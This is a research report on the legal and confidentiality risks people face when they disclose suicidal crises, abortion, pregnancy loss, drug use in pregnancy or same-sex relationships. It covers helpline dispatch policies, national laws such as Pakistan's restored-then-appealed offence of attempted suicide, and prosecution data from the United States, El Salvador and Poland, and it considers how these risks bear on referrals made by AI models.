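988 concedes that the value of a police response in preventing suicide is questionable. It requires counsellors to learn that police encounters can end in injury or death, and that an involuntary intervention can cause shame and deter people from seeking help later. The two organisations disagree mainly about whether these harms outweigh the lives that dispatch might save.

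988 has the better case when a caller has taken an overdose and is losing consciousness, because the caller can no longer ask for an ambulance and Trans Lifeline's rule, read literally, would leave them without one. Trans Lifeline's objections are more persuasive when a caller has a plan but hasn't acted, because there is still time to talk and the counsellor may be wrong about the danger.

### Whether the conversation helps, and what fear does to it

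Most callers get only a conversation. SAMHSA cites numerous studies in which most callers felt less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful afterwards. In 192 of 491 imminent-risk calls in the Gould study, counsellors judged that they had reduced the danger enough to make a rescue unnecessary. Eight of the 33 callers in Mishara's study changed their minds during an attempt.

This is good evidence that many people feel better by the end of a call, but weaker evidence that helplines prevent deaths. Some callers would have calmed down anyway, and a counsellor's judgement at the end of a call can't show what happened a week later.

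A conversation can help only if the caller is honest, and some callers hide why they called. One person told Leigh and colleagues that they start every call by denying that they are a danger to themselves, even when actively suicidal, so that the counsellor won't call the police. They then have to sound distressed enough for the counsellor to stay on the line. Another wanted to know whether the hotline could trace them but didn't ask because they feared the question would be incriminating.

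Leigh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and surveyed 210. Of the 75 who said they were unlikely to contact a hotline again, 66 said one reason was that they didn't want to meet police or other emergency responders. About half of the sample was trans and the researchers openly oppose forced intervention, so these proportions wouldn't hold for the general public. Trans Lifeline's 2015 survey of about 800 trans people also found reluctance to call. Roughly 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those said they felt unsafe doing so in a crisis.

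The worry extends beyond trans people. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring police, and 23% that they might end up in jail. Yet many people with such concerns may still call. Aubel, Lund and colleagues surveyed 3,531 Californians for *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (2026) and found that 72% would be likely to contact 988 if they or someone they knew were in crisis, as would 77% of LGBT+ respondents.

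Aubel and colleagues also asked 250 people what mattered to their decision. It was very important to 62% that the person in crisis would not go to jail, and to 71% that mental health professionals would be sent if there was imminent risk. Many people apparently want someone to come, as long as it isn't a police officer.

Uncertainty about reporting rules can also stop people from speaking openly. *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a study of young adults, describes a student at a university outside her home state who held back from telling her counsellor about her suicidal thoughts because she didn't know the local reporting laws. A user abroad who asks an assistant for help may face the same uncertainty, along with a foreign legal system.

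This fear can affect how users respond to an assistant's referral. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States and interviewed six users of AI models and ten mental health professionals about what happens when a model declines to continue a sensitive conversation. One user said that calling 988 unnecessarily could bring police to the door for a welfare check. She said 988 had checked her location during an earlier contact, and the privacy risk now made the line of very limited use to her. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided that it was right.

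The professionals generally supported referrals because they didn't trust a model to manage a crisis. They also knew that breaking a confidence can do harm. One had intervened when clients disclosed suicidal intent, and they later told her they would say nothing more in case she called the police again. She could hope to repair the relationship over later sessions, but a stranger on a crisis line may never have that chance.

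Another professional suggested that the model ask whether the person would be more likely to use 988 or Crisis Text Line, since making a choice restores some sense of control.

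## Self-harm where attempted suicide is a crime

Whether police can charge someone who survives a suicide attempt depends first on the country's law, and the organisations that track these laws disagree about how many countries make an attempt a crime. The WHO counted at least 23 in 2023. United for Global Mental Health's *Towards Care, Not Punishment*, a 2025 guide for campaigners, lists 24. suicide-decrim.network's *Country Progress*, a tracker connected with the helpline network Lifeline International, lists 25, plus 27 where the legal position is unclear. ThroughLine probably added these two figures to get its "up to 52 countries". If so, the tracker has not established that an attempt is a crime in more than half of the countries ThroughLine counts.

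### Why the counts differ

Part of the difference is timing. The 24-country list omits Pakistan, whose parliament had repealed the offence by then, and Kenya, whose High Court had struck it down. Pakistan's Federal Shariat Court has since ordered the offence restored, and Kenya's statute book still contains it. An updated list could reasonably include 24, 25 or 26 countries, depending on whether it counts these two.

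Researchers also disagree about what to count as a law. The penal codes of Sierra Leone and Trinidad and Tobago don't list attempted suicide, but both countries inherited the offence from English common law, which judges developed case by case, and never formally abolished it. United for Global Mental Health cites a 2020 news report about a 42-year-old man in Sierra Leone whom a court remanded for attempted suicide. An AI company that checked only the penal code would wrongly conclude that a user in Freetown faced no legal risk.

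Religious law also complicates the count. Mishara and Weisstub's 2016 review of criminal codes from 192 countries and states found 25 countries with specific laws and punishments for attempted suicide, and another ten where courts may punish it under sharia. The total is 25 or 35, depending on whether those ten are included. The tracker's 25 countries are almost certainly not the same as the review's 25, because several countries have repealed the offence since 2016.

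### Where the offence came from

At the beginning of the nineteenth century, most countries had laws that punished attempted suicide. *Criminalising suicide* (Dawn, 2026), written by a barrister, describes how English law treated a person who died by suicide as a felon against himself, denied him a Christian burial and forfeited his property to the Crown. Britain then spread the offence through colonial penal codes modelled on the Indian Penal Code of 1860, so Bangladesh, India, Malaysia and Singapore all had it as section 309. Britain abolished its own offence in 1961, but many former colonies kept theirs.

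Pakistan's equivalent is section 325. The text Dawn quotes is nearly identical to Bangladesh's and also requires an act, not just suicidal thoughts.

IASP reports that most countries that punish attempts treat the offence as a misdemeanour, with a penalty of one to three years in prison, a fine, or both. Pakistan's section sets a maximum of one year in prison, and Kenya's sets two. In some countries the law also affects families, because a court may invalidate the will of someone who dies by suicide.

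### Whether Pakistan's offence is back in force

Pakistan's president signed the repeal on 23 December 2022, according to The Gazette of Pakistan's *Criminal Laws (Amendment) Act, 2022* (2022). It followed a long campaign under the slogan "patients, not criminals". In 2023 a lawyer, Hammad Saeed Dar, challenged the repeal before the Federal Shariat Court, which can strike down laws it finds contrary to Islam. Two other lawyers filed a second petition in 2025. Dawn's *Shariat Court reverses move to decriminalise death by suicide* (2026) reports that three judges ruled for the petitioners on 18 May 2026.

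The government had argued that the 2022 Act didn't make suicide lawful but only removed the punishment and moved the emphasis to treatment, and that punishing people in mental distress would contradict Islamic principles of mercy. The judges objected to the claim in the Act's stated reasons that suicide always results from depression or mental illness, and listed other motives, including political hunger strikes, terrorism and the cost of medical care. They recommended enforcing the existing mental health laws for people who are mentally ill, according to The Express Tribune's *FSC strikes down suicide law amendment*.

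The court also worried that repeal let people who encourage a suicide escape prosecution, because they could no longer be accomplices to a crime. But a legislature can solve that problem without punishing survivors. Singapore repealed its offence of attempted suicide but kept a separate offence of abetting a suicide, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

According to the judgment, the 2022 Act loses its effect "immediately" and section 325 "stands restored". Article 203D of *The Constitution of Pakistan* appears to prevent that. Under this article, a ruling of this kind can't take effect until the time for appealing has run out or, if someone appeals, until the Supreme Court has disposed of the appeal. Since a 2024 amendment, the Supreme Court must do so within twelve months, after which the ruling takes effect unless the court suspends it.

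According to IASP, an appeal is ongoing before the Shariat Appellate Bench, the part of the Supreme Court that hears these cases. IANS's *Pakistani court restoring criminal penalties for attempted suicide sparks concerns* (2026) names the Pakistan Psychiatric Society as the appellant, relying on a Sri Lankan newspaper. It therefore seems that the ruling is on hold and attempted suicide is not currently an offence in Pakistan. If the Supreme Court neither decides the appeal nor suspends the ruling, the offence would return around mid-2027.

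This reading is weaker if the society wasn't a party to the original case, because only parties may appeal and the Supreme Court could reject its appeal. The federal government was a party, but its six-month period to appeal ended in November 2026. Without a valid appeal, the ruling may already be in force.

A constable or hospital clerk is unlikely to work through Article 203D. Pakistani newspapers reported in May that attempted suicide was a crime again, and The News reported that the Council of Islamic Ideology, a state body that advises on Islamic law, had endorsed the ruling. Police could therefore question a survivor under a section that is legally still on hold. An assistant that told a user in Lahore that attempted suicide is legal in Pakistan would probably be right about the law, but the user could still get into trouble at the hospital.

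### Kenya, Nigeria and Jordan

Kenya's High Court held in January 2025 that section 226 of the Penal Code, which criminalises attempted suicide, violated the constitutional rights to equality, dignity and health. Parliament has not yet removed the section. According to IASP's *The Decriminalisation of Suicide in Kenya*, a parliamentary committee recommended the repeal bill without changes in November 2025, but the bill still needed a third reading in the National Assembly, Senate approval and the president's assent. IASP's 2026 paper lists the repeal as pending and warns that police and health staff may keep enforcing the section because it is still in the code.

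Attempted suicide is still an offence in Nigeria under both the Criminal Code Act and the Penal Code. In August 2026 the Federal Executive Council, the country's cabinet, approved an amendment to decriminalise it, but the National Assembly hasn't enacted the amendment. An assistant that searched the web might find headlines about the approval and wrongly tell a user in Lagos that the law had changed.

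Jordan moved the other way in 2022, introducing an offence that, as IASP describes it, covers only attempts in public spaces and carries up to six months in prison and a fine. On that description, a person who takes an overdose at home in Amman commits no crime, but one who threatens to jump from a bridge might. A country-level label can't capture this difference, and the assistant may not know where the attempt took place unless the user mentions it.

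A fixed list of unsafe countries therefore goes out of date in both directions. By the end of 2024, a list compiled at the start of 2021 would have wrongly included Pakistan, Guyana, Ghana, Malaysia and India, which had all repealed the offence, and omitted Jordan. A list from 2025 would not reflect the ruling in Pakistan. A language model's training data goes out of date in the same way.

A user in Kuala Lumpur who gets an outdated warning about prosecution may decide not to ask for help, while a user in Amman who gets an outdated assurance may speak to the police without knowing the risk. To avoid both errors, a company would need to record when somebody last checked each country's law and whether a court case or bill was pending.

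Even where a record of repeal is accurate, officials may still intervene. When Malaysia abolished the offence of attempted suicide in 2023, it also authorised crisis intervention officers to take people into care. This is much better than custody, but a user who fears any involuntary intervention may still want to know about it.

India spent years between criminalising attempted suicide and fully decriminalising it. Its Mental Healthcare Act of 2017 presumed that anyone who attempted suicide was under severe stress, and directed the state to provide care instead of prosecuting. The old offence stayed in the penal code until 2024, so for seven years anyone who read only the penal code would have misjudged the legal risk.

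### Arrests, police at the bedside and demands for money

The evidence on enforcement is mostly testimony. Campaigners in Ghana, Kenya and other Commonwealth countries have collected accounts of police at hospital bedsides and of officers detaining people who were still unwell. In its paper, IASP summarises these accounts but gives no figures for arrests, charges or convictions. It also doesn't say whether police demand money from survivors or their families.

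Campaigners in Saint Lucia who spoke to government officials found that the police treated suicide distress calls as criminal matters. This resembles the problem with Bangladesh's 999, except that in Saint Lucia the campaigners found that no official service other than the police responded to such calls.

The News' editorial *Criminalising suicide* (2026) warns that the reports Pakistani hospitals had to make to the police could also take up time needed to save a patient's life. The editorial gives no cases or average delay. A count of prosecutions would leave out any patient who was harmed by such a delay but not charged.

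The data are thin partly because these laws encourage people to hide the suicidal behaviour that researchers would need to count. Even doctors may record a suicide as an accident to protect the relatives. United for Global Mental Health quotes a Ghanaian parliamentarian who said that nobody was willing to report a relative's suicidal intentions, because the relative might go to prison. Police may also decide not to charge a survivor, in which case there may be no court record.

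Researchers have also studied what the laws say more than how police enforce them. IASP identifies enforcement as a research gap, along with the cost of policing and imprisoning survivors, which nobody has calculated. More than 73% of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries, but most studies of decriminalisation come from rich countries or a few middle-income ones.

A low number of recorded prosecutions could mean either that police ignore the offence or that survivors avoid the places where police would find them. An individual user's risk may depend more on the local police station or hospital than on any national rate, and no source measures the risk locally.

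### Whether the law prevents suicide

The petitioners in Pakistan, like the police officer at the Dhaka meeting, argued that the threat of punishment deters attempts. They added that repeal had effectively created a "right to suicide". If the threat did save many lives, that might justify the harm it does to people who need help.

The deterrence argument is plausible for some attempts. A person planning a hunger strike or a public self-immolation may think carefully about how the state will react, and the Shariat Court was right that not every such person is mentally ill. But the law punishes only survivors, so someone who expects to die has little to fear from it. IASP also cites research in which people often acted less than ten minutes after deciding to attempt suicide, and an Indian study in which 93% of people who had attempted suicide were judged to have been psychiatrically unwell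 at the time.

These findings don't rule out deterrence, since mental illness doesn't make a person indifferent to every consequence, but they suggest that it would work only on a minority. The barrister writing in Dawn says that the Pakistani judgment cites no WHO data or medical research. Its central ground is religious, that suicide is a cardinal sin and an attempt promotes it. Suicide figures can be used to test the claim that punishment saves lives, but not to refute that religious ground.

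Two studies from 2022 tested whether these laws reduce suicide by comparing countries. In *Decriminalizing suicide attempt in the 21st century*, Lew, Lester and colleagues matched 20 countries that criminalise attempted suicide with 20 that don't, and compared their suicide rates from 2000 to 2019. They adjusted the rates for age, because a country with more people in high-risk age groups would otherwise appear worse. According to IASP, they found no substantial evidence that the criminalising countries had consistently lower rates, and concluded that the evidence was inadequate to support the claim that the laws reduce suicide.

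This result is evidence against the claim that the laws obviously work, but it doesn't show that they have no effect. With only 20 countries on each side, a small benefit could be hidden by the many other reasons national rates differ. Matching removes only the differences the researchers knew about and could match on.

*Criminalisation of suicide and suicide rates*, by Wu, Cai and colleagues, covers a much larger sample of 171 countries. Countries that penalised suicide tended to have higher suicide rates, and the link was especially strong among women in less developed, non-Muslim countries. IASP takes this correlation as support for its position, but the correlation can't show that the laws caused the higher rates.

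The study is ecological, meaning that it compares whole countries rather than individual people. It doesn't show whether those who died knew about the law, feared it or avoided a doctor because of it. Countries that punish attempts may also have fewer psychiatrists, more poverty or easier access to lethal methods, and any of these could raise the suicide rate regardless of the law. High suicide rates could also lead governments to keep the offence in the hope that it will help. A statistical model can adjust for some of these differences, but only those that researchers have measured.

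If families in criminalising countries hide more suicides, the recorded rates there will be too low. Lew and colleagues could then have found similar rates in the two groups even if the true rate was higher where attempts are criminal. The same underreporting would tend to hide the association that Wu and colleagues found, so the bias is unlikely to have created it. Their result is therefore somewhat harder for defenders of the laws to dismiss, but other explanations remain possible.

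An editorial in The News quotes WHO estimates that put Pakistan's suicide rate at 7.5 per 100,000 people in 2012 and 2.9 in 2016. Attempted suicide was a crime in both years. The editorial presents such figures as evidence that the law doesn't deter anyone, but it also reports that reliable data are missing. Estimates this unstable can't establish whether the law deters suicide.

Following one country before and after repeal avoids some of these problems, since its religion and level of development usually change slowly. Studies of Ireland, Sri Lanka, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden found no increase in suicide after reform. In Ireland, deaths of undetermined cause fell significantly, which suggests that officials had started recording suicides more accurately. Repeal can therefore raise the official suicide rate even if no more people die by suicide, and a government that didn't expect this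 might wrongly conclude that the reform had failed.

Some of the before-and-after evidence is much weaker. IASP reports that suicide deaths in Singapore fell by 45% in the nine months after decriminalisation took effect in 2020. Nine months is a short period, and the pandemic began to spread that same year, so the figure alone is little evidence that the law caused the fall. India's national suicide rate didn't rise after the 2017 reform, but less developed states recorded higher rates, which IASP attributes to a lack of investment in mental health services.

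Little empirical evidence supports the idea that punishment prevents suicide, and the before-and-after studies give some reason to think that repeal is safe. Whether punishment increases suicide is less certain. Lew and colleagues suggested that people who fear arrest if they survive may choose more lethal methods, but nobody has tested this directly.

Both comparisons also measure deaths, but an AI company making referrals needs to know whether people call for help and what happens when they do. If Pakistan makes attempted suicide a crime again, researchers could gather some of that evidence by comparing how many people came to hospital after self-harm, and how soon, before the repeal, while attempts were lawful and after the penalty returned. They would need records that hospitals kept separately from the police, because otherwise a fall in admissions might only mean that doctors had gone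 back to recording overdoses as accidents.

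## Abortion and pregnancy loss

A pregnant user's legal risk depends on three easily confused questions: whether abortion is legal where she is, whether the authorities can prosecute her for ending or losing her pregnancy, and whether a clinician must or may report her to the police. In South Carolina, abortion is illegal after about six weeks, but the law forbids prosecuting a woman for having one. Yet prosecutors there have charged more women over their conduct in pregnancy than prosecutors in any other state, mostly over alleged drug use. An assistant could correctly tell a user in Charleston that she can't be prosecuted for an abortion and still leave her at risk of prosecution if she tells a nurse about other drugs she has taken.

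### The law in five places

| Place | Is abortion legal? | Can the pregnant person be prosecuted? | Must or may clinicians report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | Until about six weeks, with a few later exceptions | Not for an abortion, but often for drug use | No duty to report an abortion, but a duty to report suspected child abuse |
| California | Yes, until the fetus could survive outside the womb, and later to protect life or health | State law forbids it for the outcome of a pregnancy | No duty to report an abortion; a positive drug test at birth is not enough for a child abuse report |
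| El Salvador | Never | Yes, for abortion or homicide | A duty to report crimes, unless professional secrecy applies |
| Poland | Only if the pregnancy threatens life or health, or results from a crime | No, but helpers can be | No duty to report a patient's own abortion |
| England and Wales | Until 24 weeks in most cases, with doctors' approval | Not since April 2026 | No duty to report an abortion |

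Most American abortion laws punish people who provide abortions, not the women who have them. Nevada is the only state where prosecutors can charge a woman for inducing her own abortion, according to the Kansas Press Association's *900+ women nationwide criminally charged for their conduct during pregnancies* (2026). In 2026 a South Carolina Senate committee approved a penalty of up to two years in prison for such women. The bill stalled, but a lobbyist whose group supported it expects lawmakers to revive it.

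*Self-Care, Criminalized* (Huss, Diaz-Tello and Samari, 2023) found no state or federal law that required anyone to report a self-managed abortion, meaning one without a clinician. But clinicians must report suspected child abuse, and South Carolina's Supreme Court decided in 1997 that a viable fetus counts as a child under the state's child-endangerment law. A doctor there may have to report a pregnant patient's methamphetamine use even with no duty to report her use of abortion pills.

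In California, a report based solely on a parent's drug use goes to child welfare officials, not the police. In 2022 the state also barred criminal and civil penalties for the outcome of a pregnancy. Pregnancy Justice's *Pregnancy as a Crime* (2025) still lists California among 16 states where prosecutors brought pregnancy-related cases between June 2022 and June 2024, though the California prosecution may have begun before the new law took effect.

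El Salvador has banned abortion in all circumstances since 1998. A woman who ends her pregnancy faces two to eight years in prison. Prosecutors have also charged women with aggravated homicide, which carries 30 to 50 years, after what the women described as miscarriages or stillbirths. In 2008 a hospital doctor reported a patient known as Manuela, who had arrived after losing her pregnancy. A court sentenced her to 30 years, and she died of cancer in custody. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that El Salvador had violated her rights, and ordered the state to clarify its rules on medical confidentiality in such cases. An assistant can't safely promise a bleeding user in San Salvador that her doctor won't report her, but she may die if she stays at home.

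Poland's law doesn't punish a woman for her own abortion, but anyone who helps her outside the legal exceptions faces up to three years in prison. In July 2024 parliament narrowly rejected a bill to change this. Police can therefore investigate an abortion even when the patient has committed no crime. In 2023 a woman in Kraków who had taken abortion pills told her psychiatrist that she was in distress. The psychiatrist called the emergency number out of concern for her mental health. Police followed the woman to hospital and took her phone and laptop, although neither suicidal thoughts nor her abortion was a crime.

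The Crime and Policing Act removed women from the criminal law on abortion in England and Wales when it received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, as the abortion provider BPAS (2026) announced. It also pardons women with past convictions. The rules for clinicians haven't changed, according to EMJ's *Women Removed from Abortion Laws in England and Wales* (2026). DESIblitz's *Abortion Decriminalised for Women in England and Wales* reports that doctors and others who act outside the law can still face prosecution.

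The change doesn't cover the whole United Kingdom. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholars, noted that abortion was a common-law crime in Scotland, while Northern Ireland had already decriminalised it. An assistant that knows only that a user is in the UK can't tell which law applies.

### How cases begin

Huss and colleagues' study for the American legal group If/When/How covers 2000 to 2020, before the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in June 2022. The researchers searched news archives, legal databases and court records for people whom police had investigated or arrested on suspicion of having a self-managed abortion or helping with one. They found 61 cases in 26 states. Seven cases involved minors, and the detailed analysis covers the other 54, which involved adults.

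Health workers reported 39% of the adult cases to the police, and social workers reported another 6%. Friends, parents, partners and other acquaintances reported 26%. Another 18% began in other ways, such as an anonymous tip, a 911 call or the discovery of remains. The records didn't show how the remaining 11% began.

Some patients had only answered a clinician's questions. A woman in Texas went to an emergency room because of blood loss after taking pills. She told the staff everything, and they contacted the police. In Iowa, a pregnant woman fell down the stairs and asked to go to hospital for a check-up. She confided to a nurse that she had once considered abortion or adoption. The staff told police that she had thrown herself down the stairs. She denied it, but officers arrested her for attempted feticide.

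These percentages can't show how often clinicians report patients, because they cover only cases that reached the police and leave out clinicians who treated a woman and told nobody. The alleged abortions also happened unusually late. Where the records gave the stage of pregnancy, 87% took place in the second or third trimester and only 4% in the first. A user who took pills at seven weeks is therefore unlike most of the people in the study, and an assistant that warned her of likely arrest would be exaggerating.

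Only 14 of the 61 cases arose in states where self-managed abortion was or had been a crime. Of the 42 adults whose cases went to court, 83% faced charges under other laws, including those on homicide, child abuse and the handling of remains. Prosecutors or judges dropped 12 of these cases, but most of the defendants had already spent time in jail. In Georgia, a woman accused of "malice murder" was held without bond for several days before the prosecutor conceded that the law didn't seem to permit the charge.

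Police used digital evidence in ten of the 61 cases, always after somebody had reported the person. None of the cases began with police tracking someone through their devices. In one case, prosecutors used a woman's online searches about miscarriage to show criminal intent. In another, a woman's long text exchange with her best friend helped persuade a jury to convict. All of these cases began before ChatGPT existed, but prosecutors could use a conversation in which a user asks an assistant about pills in the same ways.

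People who help are also at risk. Fourteen of the 54 adults were suspected of assisting someone else, so an assistant's assurance that "women can't be prosecuted" would not cover the legal position of a mother or boyfriend who asked the question.

### Drug use in pregnancy

Allegations of abortion make up a small part of American pregnancy prosecutions. In its latest count, covering the three years from June 2022, Pregnancy Justice, a group that supports abortion rights, found 902 women facing 955 charges in 23 states, according to the Kansas Press Association. Of these charges, 876 were for child abuse, neglect or endangerment. The researchers recorded 871 allegations of drug or other substance use, 77 of failing to get prenatal care, and 13 of obtaining, seeking or researching an abortion. South Carolina (381), Oklahoma (222) and Alabama (204) accounted for almost nine in ten cases.

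*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the ruling that ended the federal right to abortion, explains less of the rise in these prosecutions than their timing suggests. Walker (2026) points out in *Prosecutors Filed Over 900 Cases of “Pregnancy-Related Crimes” Since Dobbs* that prosecutors relied mainly on criminal laws that long predate the new bans. The count has also grown as researchers obtained more records. Bach (2026) notes in *What’s Dobbs Got to Do With It?* that one update added 102 prosecutions to the total for the first two years after the ruling, bringing it to 412.

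In that two-year count, Alabama and Oklahoma had 304 cases, and the other 14 states had 108 combined. South Carolina's 381 in the new count could reflect a surge in the third year, but the researchers probably also found older cases there. When the first-year figure of 210 came out, Pregnancy Justice itself cautioned that better counting might explain the increase, according to Mother Jones' *Criminalizing Pregnancy* (2024).

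In 264 of the 412 cases in the two-year data, someone obtained or disclosed information for the prosecution in a medical setting. Substance use was the only allegation in 268 cases. Methamphetamine and cannabis were the most common substances, but 22 cases listed medication-assisted treatment, such as methadone, which doctors use to treat opioid addiction. Prosecutors didn't have to prove harm to the fetus or infant for 378 of the 441 charges.

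Far more women are reported to police than are charged. Castellano (2026), in *Tens of Thousands of Mothers Were Flagged to Police*, found more than 70,000 cases referred to law enforcement over alleged substance use in pregnancy, and considers this a significant undercount. Many referrals relied on flawed hospital drug tests. These figures and Pregnancy Justice's cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate a prosecution rate, but the gap between them is wide enough to suggest that few referrals lead to charges.

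An emergency call can also lead to criminal charges. Truthout's *Over 200 pregnant people have faced criminal charges* describes officers who revived a pregnant woman with Narcan, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, and afterwards charged her with abuse of her "unborn child". The treatment may well have saved her life. Good Samaritan overdose laws protect callers from some drug charges, but may not cover a child abuse charge. An assistant could therefore be wrong to assure a pregnant user that such a law protects her, even in a state that has one.

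A pregnancy loss alone can lead to an accusation. Mother Jones describes a woman named Marsh who faced a homicide charge after losing a pregnancy and was later cleared by a grand jury. Of the 210 prosecutions in the first year after *Dobbs*, 22 involved a loss, according to News From The States. The outlet also quotes a caution that such cases are a very tiny percentage of all pregnancy losses. A user who is miscarrying is far more likely to need medical help than legal help.

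### The Burgess case

The best-known American case involving private messages began in Norfolk, Nebraska, when police opened an inquiry on 26 April 2022, two months before *Dobbs*. According to Today, prosecutors said Celeste Burgess, then 17, had told a coworker about a miscarriage and needing to dig up and burn the body.

According to Norfolk Police Division's *Affidavit in Support of Search Warrant* (2022), a detective obtained Celeste's medical records on 29 April and interviewed her and her mother, Jessica. Celeste said that she had unexpectedly given birth to a stillborn baby at home. That day the two women took police to where they had buried the body with a young man's help. The man said they had first tried to burn it, and the exhumed body appeared to have burns.

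Celeste looked up a message on Facebook Messenger to establish the date of the birth, which was 22 April. Police saw her scroll through her messages and thought her account might contain more about the case, KVIA reported, and they sought a warrant.

Police served a search warrant on Meta, Facebook's parent company, on 7 June. By 13 June they had the data from the accounts of Jessica and her daughter, Celeste. In messages from 20 April, the two discussed pills that Jessica had ordered, when to take the second one, and burning the evidence. On 14 June a friend of Celeste's told prosecutors that she had been there when Celeste took the first pill. Two days later police searched the house and seized 13 phones and computers.

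Many reports misstate how far along the pregnancy was. *Today* gives 23 weeks, but according to the medical records it was at 23 weeks and two days on 8 March, more than six weeks before the birth. Based on the due date of 3 July, the birth came at almost 30 weeks, the figure that Catholic News Agency (2022) uses. Nebraska already banned abortion from 20 weeks, so this abortion would have been illegal there whatever the Supreme Court decided.

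Police opened the investigation and found the body without the messages. The first charges, over the remains, came before the Facebook warrant and the abortion charges came after it, according to ABA Journal's *Mom is charged with aiding daughter's illegal abortion*. The messages gave prosecutors written evidence that Jessica had supplied the pills and that both women had planned the abortion. They also helped police justify searching the house. The friend's account might have supported an abortion charge on its own, but she came forward only after police had the messages, and no trial tested how strong the case would have been without them.

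Jessica pleaded guilty to tampering with human remains, false reporting and providing an illegal abortion. Fox 32 Chicago's *Nebraska abortion case* reports that she was sentenced to two years in prison, with concurrent one-year terms for the first two counts and an additional year for the abortion count. Celeste, who was 19 by then, received two years' probation, beginning with 90 days in jail, for what she had done with the remains, Courthouse News reported.

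Meta said that the warrants didn't mention abortion and that the investigation concerned a stillborn baby who had been burned and buried. A company with a policy of resisting warrants in abortion cases would not have known to resist these. An AI company could face the same difficulty with a warrant for chats.

### Which services can keep a secret

American clinics and hospitals must usually follow the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It restricts what they disclose, but it allows them to give police information under a warrant or court order, to make reports that state law requires and to report child abuse. HIPAA permits these disclosures but does not itself require them. Farah Diaz-Tello, who co-wrote the If/When/How study, told Vásquez that many clinicians wrongly believe they must report a self-managed abortion. She was speaking after Texas police arrested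 Lizelle Herrera, whose act was not a crime there.

Huss and colleagues think that a clinician who makes such a report when no state law requires it probably violates HIPAA. This would do little to help the patient, since regulators can penalise the hospital only after the police have contacted her.

In April 2024 the US health department tried to strengthen the law. Its new rule prohibited clinics, hospitals and insurers from disclosing records to help investigate or punish someone merely for seeking, obtaining, providing or assisting with lawful reproductive care. Police who asked for records that might relate to such care had to attest that they didn't want them for a prohibited purpose. The rule would have helped, for instance, a Texan who had a legal abortion in Colorado and whose Texas doctor then held the record.

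Carmen Purl, a Texas doctor, sued, arguing that the rule made it harder for her to report child abuse. In June 2025 federal judge Matthew Kacsmaryk struck down most of the rule nationwide, holding that the department had exceeded its authority and unlawfully limited state rules on reporting child abuse. HIPAA's older protections still apply. The ruling matters most for people who travel for a legal abortion, because the 2024 rule never protected unlawful care and would not have prevented most of the drug prosecutions that Pregnancy Justice counts.

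HIPAA may not cover crisis pregnancy centres, which typically offer free tests and ultrasound scans and encourage women to continue their pregnancies. The law covers a health provider only if it handles certain transactions electronically, such as billing an insurer, and a centre that charges nobody may never do so. State privacy law might still apply, and breaking a promise of confidentiality could be a deceptive business practice. But a frightened user might reasonably assume that a place with a nurse and a scanner follows the same privacy rules as a clinic. ThroughLine's helpline directory has no documented field for whether health privacy law covers a service, so an assistant would need another way to check before recommending a centre.

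For legal questions, a lawyer is usually the safer person to tell, because American law generally protects what a client tells a lawyer in order to get legal advice. If/When/How runs the Repro Legal Helpline, which offers free and confidential legal services. People with medical questions about a miscarriage or abortion can call or text the M+A Hotline to reach a health care provider. Neither service can treat heavy bleeding, and neither is much use to someone in a country such as Poland or El Salvador.

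A hotline's confidentiality also doesn't protect what is on the user's own phone. In the cases Huss and colleagues studied, some people handed over their devices when police simply asked. Police could then read a text to a confidential hotline as easily as a text to a friend.

### The case for bans and reporting

People who support abortion bans agree that a fetus is a human being whom the law should protect, but they disagree about whether to punish women. The most prominent American anti-abortion groups would prosecute providers. Eric Scheidler, who leads one of these groups, the Pro-Life Action League, told reporters in an article carried by the Kansas Press Association that prosecuting women would require a police state, because officers would have to investigate every miscarriage.

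The self-described abolitionist movement regards this as inconsistent. Its members argue that if an embryo has the same right to life as a child, the law should treat a woman who ends her pregnancy like anyone else who kills a person. T. Russell Hunter of Abolitionists Rising accepts that innocent women may be investigated after a miscarriage, but he blames people who have illegal abortions for this.

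Hunter's position follows more directly from the premise, but Scheidler is right that enforcing it would require the police to question many women who had miscarried, because a miscarriage and an abortion with pills can look alike to a clinician. The law already allows such suspicion of patients in a few cases, and a general duty to investigate would extend it to anyone who sought help for bleeding.

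Supporters of prosecuting women for drug use in pregnancy say it protects the fetus. Such drug use can be dangerous, and a doctor who suspects that a newborn is at risk has a good reason to involve someone who can protect the child. But that is a stronger argument for a child welfare assessment than for a criminal charge, particularly where prosecutors don't have to show any harm. The argument for prosecution also assumes that women will keep coming to hospital when they know a drug test might lead to a charge.

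The argument for reporting is strongest late in pregnancy. Police who are told about a burned and buried body, as in Norfolk, can't know whether a baby was born alive without investigating. In Britain, the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children (SPUC) objects that the 2026 Act lets women end their own pregnancies at any stage without facing prosecution. In *Abortion up-to-birth now law in England & Wales*, SPUC also complains that Parliament made the change with minimal time and scrutiny. Opponents in the House of Lords proposed requiring an in-person appointment before a woman could receive abortion drugs, but lost by 191 votes to 119, according to SPUC's *Decriminalisation of abortion* (2026). An appointment could catch a mistaken estimate of how far along a pregnancy is that a phone call might miss, before the woman took the pills and without involving the police.

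## Same-sex relationships and sexual assault

Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act punishes sexual acts, and states that someone merely suspected of being homosexual commits no offence. A man there who tells an assistant that he is gay has therefore not admitted to a crime unless he also says that he slept with his boyfriend. Bangladesh's law similarly punishes suicide attempts but not suicidal thoughts. In Uganda, however, suspicion alone can still get someone arrested, evicted or attacked, so a referral that reveals a user's sexuality can be dangerous even when there is nothing to prosecute.

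### Where same-sex acts are illegal

ILGA World's *Pride Month*, an update from a global federation of LGBTI organisations, counted 65 UN member states that criminalised consensual same-sex acts in May 2026. The federation's count a year earlier was 64, according to OUTinPerth. Burkina Faso and Trinidad and Tobago had since joined the list, and Saint Lucia had left it.

The total has changed twice since May. On 12 June, Niger's military government brought in a new penal code that criminalises same-sex relations (Lavers, 2026, *Niger recriminalizes homosexuality*). That raised the total to 66 countries (Stewart, 2026, *Homosexuality is now illegal in 66 nations*). Trinidad and Tobago left the list again in November, so the total is now 65 if no other country has changed its law.

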